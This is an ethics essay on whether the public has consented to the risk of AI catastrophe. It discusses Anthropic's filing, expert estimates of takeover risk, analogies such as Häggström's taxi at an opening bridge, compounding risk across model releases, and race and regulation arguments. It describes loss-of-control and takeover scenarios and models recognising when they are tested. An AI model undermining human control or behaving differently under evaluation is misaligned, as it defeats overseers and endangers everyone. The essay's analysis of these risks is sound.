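In October 2026 Anthropic published the filing that American law requires before a company sells shares to the public. The filing warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Risk factors took up 93 of its 335 pages, by the count in Ortutay's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026). A chart in Mills's *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (2026) puts that at about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. So people who bought the shares had ample warning that they might lose their money. (Someone whose pension fund bought them may have had none.)

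It is much less clear that these investors accepted the danger to their lives. Suppose a villager buys shares in the factory whose fumes drift over her house. She would breathe the fumes whether she bought the shares or not, so buying them shows that she wants the dividends, not that she consents to the fumes. She may have less standing to complain than neighbours who own no shares, since she is helping to pay for the factory and hopes to profit from it. Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) points out that the law required the company to warn the buyers, but "nobody asked the rest of us".

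The founders of these companies have the best claim to be participants. They chose to build frontier AI knowing it might be deadly, and they can accept a risk to their own lives, as a boxer can.

Employees also chose their work and can resign. But resigning would not reduce a researcher's danger, so staying is poor evidence that she accepts it. She may be staying because she hopes to make the models safer. Butterick (2026), in *Big AI to humanity*, mentions that workers at one AI company were posting gloomy messages that September about AI wiping out humanity. It would be odd to conclude that they had agreed to that risk by taking a salary.

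Rival AI developers agreed to compete for customers, and each exposes the others to the same sort of danger. Google can hardly complain that OpenAI is taking a risk that Google takes too. Two pilots in the same airspace also endanger each other, but the public is like a householder below them, who is exposed to the danger without imposing a similar one in return.

Almost a billion people use general-purpose AI, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Most of them have accepted some terms, usually without reading them. If that click is consent at all, it probably covers wrong answers and lost files. Someone who asks a chatbot for a soup recipe hasn't agreed to let its developer endanger her life by building its next model. She has benefited from the company's work, but that obliges her at most to pay for the service.

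Some people have contributed to AI without choosing to. Butterick, a lawyer, author and programmer, learned in 2022 that AI companies had trained models on his work. He counts 142 American copyright cases about such training and represents the plaintiffs in eight. Whatever the courts decide, these authors resemble witnesses under subpoena more than poker players because they never agreed to take part, though unlike witnesses they received no notice.

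Some people have done none of these things. Joan, who never wanted a car, has never used a chatbot either. Bengio and colleagues estimate that in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, fewer than one person in ten uses AI. All these people are bystanders. Nearly all the users, most of the investors and probably many of the employees are also bystanders as far as the danger to their lives is concerned.

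### How large the danger might be

The gravest danger is what Bengio and colleagues call loss of control, in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible. This would require systems with the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and enough access to computers and other resources to do damage. Some experts think the result could be human extinction, while others find the scenario implausible.

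That report, published in February, concluded that current systems lacked the necessary abilities. But its evidence was from before December 2025, and it noted that the length of the tasks AI agents could complete had been doubling about every seven months. Models were also getting better at recognising when someone was testing them, which makes reassuring test results less reliable. Since then, models have broken into real organisations' systems during tests.

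In November 2026 the researcher Paul Christiano gave a much more alarming estimate. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that he told an audience in Toronto there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Christiano helped invent the technique of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. By a takeover he means that AI systems with goals of their own would be in charge, and that a person trying to stop them would do no better than one trying to stop the American military. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes this definition and his view that many people would quite likely die.

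A few days later, in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano put the risk over the next year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher than 10 per cent if developers went ahead at full speed. He also saw perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence, meaning AI much better than humans at almost everything, within a year. He was speaking as a private citizen. According to Constantin's *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026), Christiano wants developers to stop improving their training methods for now and admits that this view is not widely held.

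In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) think AI will keep improving quickly but will transform society only as fast as people and organisations can change. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials will still take years unless someone reforms them. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet rather than to a separate species.

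They also see a growing gap between what AI can do when success is easy to check and what it can do when it isn't. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers leading AI agents wrote. Christiano cites the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems produced in about a month. Both observations can be correct, because it is easier to check a proof than to judge whether research was worth doing. But it is also easy to check whether you have broken into a computer, so the gap is less comforting about the abilities a takeover would require.

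Nobody can settle this dispute by looking up how often takeovers have happened before. Suppose the chance of a takeover this year is 10 per cent, and that a takeover would have a one in ten chance of killing Joan. Her risk for the year is then 1 in 100, which is a hundred times the most that Britain's HSE will tolerate for a member of the public. Christiano would have to have overestimated the chance of a takeover a hundredfold for her risk to be 1 in 10,000, which is HSE's limit.

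Most developers don't use a limit of that kind. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, by Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), explains that these developers set thresholds for what a model can do, such as helping someone build a weapon, and that each company applies its thresholds differently. Some treat crossing a threshold as a reason to stop, and others as a reason to add safeguards. In American aviation, by contrast, a public regulator, rather than the airlines and manufacturers, decides how often a catastrophic accident is acceptable.

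### A taxi at an opening bridge

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines that you are in a taxi with your two closest relatives. A bridge ahead is starting to lift, and the driver asks whether to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car, so you say no.

Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was then deciding whether to release a model called GPT-5. He admits that the cases differ, but thinks each difference gives Altman more reason for restraint than the driver had. Nobody knows the probability that a new model will cause a catastrophe. The stakes are also far higher, since GPT-5 might do much more good than saving five minutes but eight billion people might die. And Altman had asked hardly any of the people whose lives he might be risking, whereas the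 driver asked his passengers.

He is clearly right that nobody asked the public. His point about the unknown probability is less straightforward, because the true figure might be tiny. But a man who finds a revolver and doesn't know how many bullets are in it shouldn't test it on a sleeping stranger. Häggström similarly argues that developers should have to show that a model is safe before they release it.

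He also gives the first nuclear test, in July 1945, as a precedent. Some physicists had worried beforehand that the explosion might set the atmosphere on fire. Colleagues who studied the question thought this very unlikely, but their report recommended further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. The test went ahead anyway, though the people running it did not know, as we do now, that the atmosphere couldn't catch fire.

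The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has proposed that each of us has a "Faust parameter", the highest chance of human extinction we would accept in return for continued AI development. His is 2 per cent, and he argues that advanced AI might save us from the many other dangers humanity faces. Häggström doesn't give a figure for his own, but says it is far below the present risk, which he puts in double digits.

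Aaronson can reasonably decide what risk he would accept for himself. But a 2 per cent risk of human extinction falls on everyone, and Joan may be willing to accept only one in a million. If the companies adopt his figure, she has to bear that risk too.

Like Hansson, Häggström doubts that medicine's rule of informed consent can solve this problem, because it would give everyone a veto. He therefore calls for "democratically legitimate collective consent". That would require elections with campaigns centred on AI risk, and voters who understood that risk. In August 2025, he wrote that neither existed.

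He argues for elections partly because AI would transform work and the rest of society even if nothing went badly wrong, and this part of his case is convincing. Rules about AI in schools, offices and courts have to be much the same for everybody, so a majority can settle them, as it can settle whether to fluoridate the water. It is harder to see how a majority could consent on Joan's behalf to a risk of her death. At most, the voters could decide that the risk was justified, and they would still owe her the reasons.

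### Thirty-five releases

Even someone who accepts a 2 per cent risk should ask whether it covers one release or all of them. Häggström warns that if Altman may take a 2 per cent risk with GPT-5, he may presumably take another with GPT-6, and other companies may do the same with their own models. After a few dozen such releases, Häggström says, humanity is more likely to be extinct than alive.

If each release has a 2 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, given that no earlier release has, the chance of getting through *n* releases without one is 0.98 to the power of *n*.

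| Releases | Chance of no catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 1 | 98.0% |
| 10 | 81.7% |
| 20 | 66.8% |
| 34 | 50.3% |
| 35 | 49.3% |
| 100 | 13.3% |

So the chance of avoiding catastrophe falls below half at the thirty-fifth release. Thirty-five releases isn't very many. Bengio and colleagues list twelve language systems as examples, nearly all from different developers. If each had three successors, that would make 36 releases, although not all would be at the frontier.

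The calculation assumes that the risk from each release is independent of the others, which may be wrong. Suppose safety depends only on whether today's methods for controlling AI work on very capable models. If they do, every release is safe, and if they don't, the first sufficiently capable model is a disaster. The total risk could then be close to 2 per cent however many models the companies release. But it could also be higher than the table suggests, because later models will be more capable.

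OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and nobody lost control of it. That is little evidence that the risk was below 2 per cent. Even 35 uneventful releases in a row would be weak evidence, since we would expect such a run about half the time if each release carried a 2 per cent risk.

For the total risk to stay at 2 per cent over 35 separate releases, each can carry a risk of no more than about 1 in 1,700. No company can keep the total within that limit by looking only at its own next model. The same problem arose with the 200 workshops that shared out the factory's fumes. Somebody has to add up the risks from all the releases, which Joan is in no position to do.

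### Russian roulette and what the public gets from it

In February 2026 Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard textbook on AI, accused governments of letting private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" and called this a total dereliction of duty (Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*). People who play Russian roulette point the gun at their own heads, whereas Russell is describing something more like the man who pulled the trigger on a sleeping stranger.

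In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, denies that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He says the chance depends on how carefully developers train their models, how well they can see what is going on inside them, and whether they hold back a model when something looks wrong.

This is a fair correction. The number of bullets in a loaded revolver is fixed, whereas a careful developer can make its models safer. But the correction answers only part of the complaint, because the developer still decides how careful to be on everyone else's behalf. If the man with the revolver removed five of its six bullets, we would be glad, but we would still want him to justify pointing it at anyone.

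One answer is that AI is worth having. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If Joan has an illness that might soon be curable, she may want the companies to hurry, and if she is well now, she will probably be ill one day. A risk that brings her benefits like these is easier to justify to her than the factory's fumes.

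But the *extra* risk of getting the benefits sooner still needs justifying. About 60 million people die each year, or roughly one in 130. Suppose waiting a year would delay an invention that prevented all of those deaths. Not waiting would then give the average person a little under a 0.8 per cent chance of being saved. If hurrying also added 1 per cent to the chance of everyone dying, it would leave the average person worse off, even with this far too generous estimate of the benefits. Hurrying might still be better for someone who is already dying. If waiting made AI hardly any safer, hurrying would be better for nearly everyone.

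The companies can also reply that no major technology has ever waited for everyone's permission. Nobody held a worldwide vote on electricity or the car. This is true, and much of what AI does to people who never joined needs no permission anyway. Bengio and colleagues report signs that AI has reduced the demand for freelance writing and translation. A translator who loses clients to a chatbot is badly off, but she had no more claim to those clients than Owen had to the hotel. (If the developer trained the chatbot on her translations without asking, she may have a separate complaint.)

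The reply is weaker when people's lives are in danger. Cars killed people a few at a time, so the survivors could add seat belts and speed limits. Developers can't recall a model once they have published its weights, the numbers that make it work, and if an accident killed everyone, nobody could add safeguards afterwards. Some past technologies also set a bad example, such as leaded petrol, which people were exposed to without being asked.

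How well this reply works therefore depends on who is right about the risk. If Kapoor and colleagues are right, institutions will have time to adapt, and the comparison with electricity is good. They want a wide range of defences, including making society better able to withstand failures. But they don't suggest that the public has agreed to anything, and their defences will require much work from people who don't build AI.

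### If we stop, somebody worse will do it

Many developers would say that Joan will face a risk from AI whatever they do. Amodei writes that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". Russell has some sympathy with the people who make this argument. He believes the heads of the main companies would each like to disarm, but that a company that did so alone would lose its place to competitors and its investors would remove its head.

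Applbaum separates two arguments that are easy to confuse here, one from "no difference" and the other from "self-defeat". According to the first, doing something harmful makes no difference if somebody else would do it anyway. If Sanson had refused to behead people, Paris would have found another executioner.

This argument would excuse too much. A pickpocket can't defend himself by showing that another member of the league was about to take the same wallet. The owner has a claim against each of them, regardless of what the other planned to do. It may also be untrue that one AI company makes no difference. Each additional company releases its own models, which add to the total risk, and gives the others a reason to go faster.

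The leading companies might achieve a good deal by stopping together, even if one company stopping alone would achieve nothing. According to Constantin, Christiano thinks a pause would be reasonably likely to happen if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on it.

The argument from self-defeat is better. Suppose a drunk man is climbing into the driver's seat of a bus full of sleeping passengers at the top of a mountain road. You have had only two driving lessons, but you push in front of him and drive the bus down yourself. You were right to endanger the passengers without asking them, because refusing to do so would have left them in worse danger. Applbaum allows this exception for bans that would defeat their own purpose.

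A careful developer might be in your position, but only if the conditions that held on the bus also hold for AI. The drunk man really was going to drive, you were safer than he was, and you couldn't simply take away the keys. You also had to drive no faster than you needed to and hand over to a qualified driver as soon as one turned up.

A company can't easily judge fairly whether it would develop AI more safely than its rivals. Häggström recounts how OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, now part of Google, and how the founders of Anthropic and then xAI distrusted OpenAI. At most one of the four can be the most careful, but the argument that a safer company should build AI has so far helped to produce four companies building it.

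Christiano says that "extremely unsophisticated actors" recently got into the internal systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to copy most of their work on training methods. If rivals can steal a careful company's discoveries, each discovery may help the same rivals it was supposed to keep behind. He therefore wants the companies to fix their security, which he thinks could take six to twelve months, before they improve their methods any further.

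Keeping the speed down is the condition a company can most easily show it is trying to meet. In September Amodei said that developers must improve their models more slowly. He deserves credit for saying so, but whether Anthropic does slow down matters more. In its filing, the company warned investors that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place.

A company that met all these conditions would have a good justification, but it still wouldn't have Joan's permission. It would owe her an honest account of the risk and a serious effort to end the race. If, as the race argument assumes, the public will be in danger whatever anyone does, somebody has to choose which danger it will face, and the choice must be the same for everyone. Ignace faced a similar choice about existing nuclear waste and held a vote. The race argument is therefore a better reason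 to let the public decide than to let a company decide alone, though companies seldom mention this.

### Who has spoken for the public

The public has so far expressed its views mostly through polls. Häggström thinks that polls, at least in the West, reveal a silent majority for slowing AI development. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against dangerous AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults. Of these, 64 per cent thought that nobody should build superhuman AI until it is proved safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever build it. Only 5 per cent supported fast development without regulation.

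The survey came from a campaign group, so its results need some caution. Its two thousand respondents can't refuse on behalf of everyone else, but Joan doesn't need a majority behind her, because her claim stands until she waives it. The survey is mainly useful against anyone who says the public would have agreed if asked, since most respondents apparently wouldn't have.

The same institute organised the *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that this could be done safely. The signatories spoke only for themselves, but they were right to ask for public buy-in. They didn't say how to measure it, or whether Americans could give it on behalf of people in Kenya. Even with strong buy-in, a minority would still have refused.

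The American government has taken a different approach. On 29 September 2026, companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the law firm Arnold & Porter describes in *What's In A Name?* (2026) as a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. These promises are useful and may make Joan safer. But the companies made them to a president, who can speak at most for Americans, and promising to be more careful doesn't give them permission for the risk that remains.

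Some members of Congress want to forbid the risk altogether. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. According to the magazine *Reason*, in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain traits that might lead to it. So far the bill represents only its supporters' views. If it became law, it would also affect people who had no vote on it, such as a patient abroad hoping for a cure. She could complain of a real disappointment, but unless someone owed her the cure, the ban would leave her without a benefit, whereas the companies put her life at risk.

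Amodei's proposals of 30 November fall between the accord and a ban. He wants the law to require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. He also suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports his warning that people shouldn't trust big technology companies to regulate themselves. Amodei heads one of those companies, so he can't speak for the public either. But if Congress adopted his proposals, someone other than the developer could refuse permission, as a regulator can in aviation.

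Whether Congress will do so is uncertain. Stanton describes American legislation as largely stalled, but the Democrats, whose leaders have joined calls for a bill, take control of both houses in January 2027. An observer quoted in the same article thinks voters in the midterm elections were signalling that they are "unhappy about AI". That is a complaint about the present. The new Congress can learn very little from it about how much risk those voters would accept, and nobody had asked them about a specific figure.

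Even a perfect American law would come from an electorate that excludes most of the people AI affects. The United States has about 4 per cent of the world's people, and its children can't vote. In *AI and the Social Contract*, Chung and Schiff (2025) note this mismatch between technology that reaches the whole world and governments whose authority stops at a border. They focus mainly on how governments use AI, such as in policing and welfare. They test this use against the very different theories of Hobbes, Locke, Rousseau, Rawls and Nozick, and find that it falls short of all five. Häggström proposes following American regulation with binding international agreements. Such agreements could represent more people, though many of the governments signing them would never have consulted their own citizens.

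There may also be very little time. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares slow political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. If Christiano is right, there is about a one in three chance that somebody will have built superintelligence by November 2027, a year before the next American presidential election.
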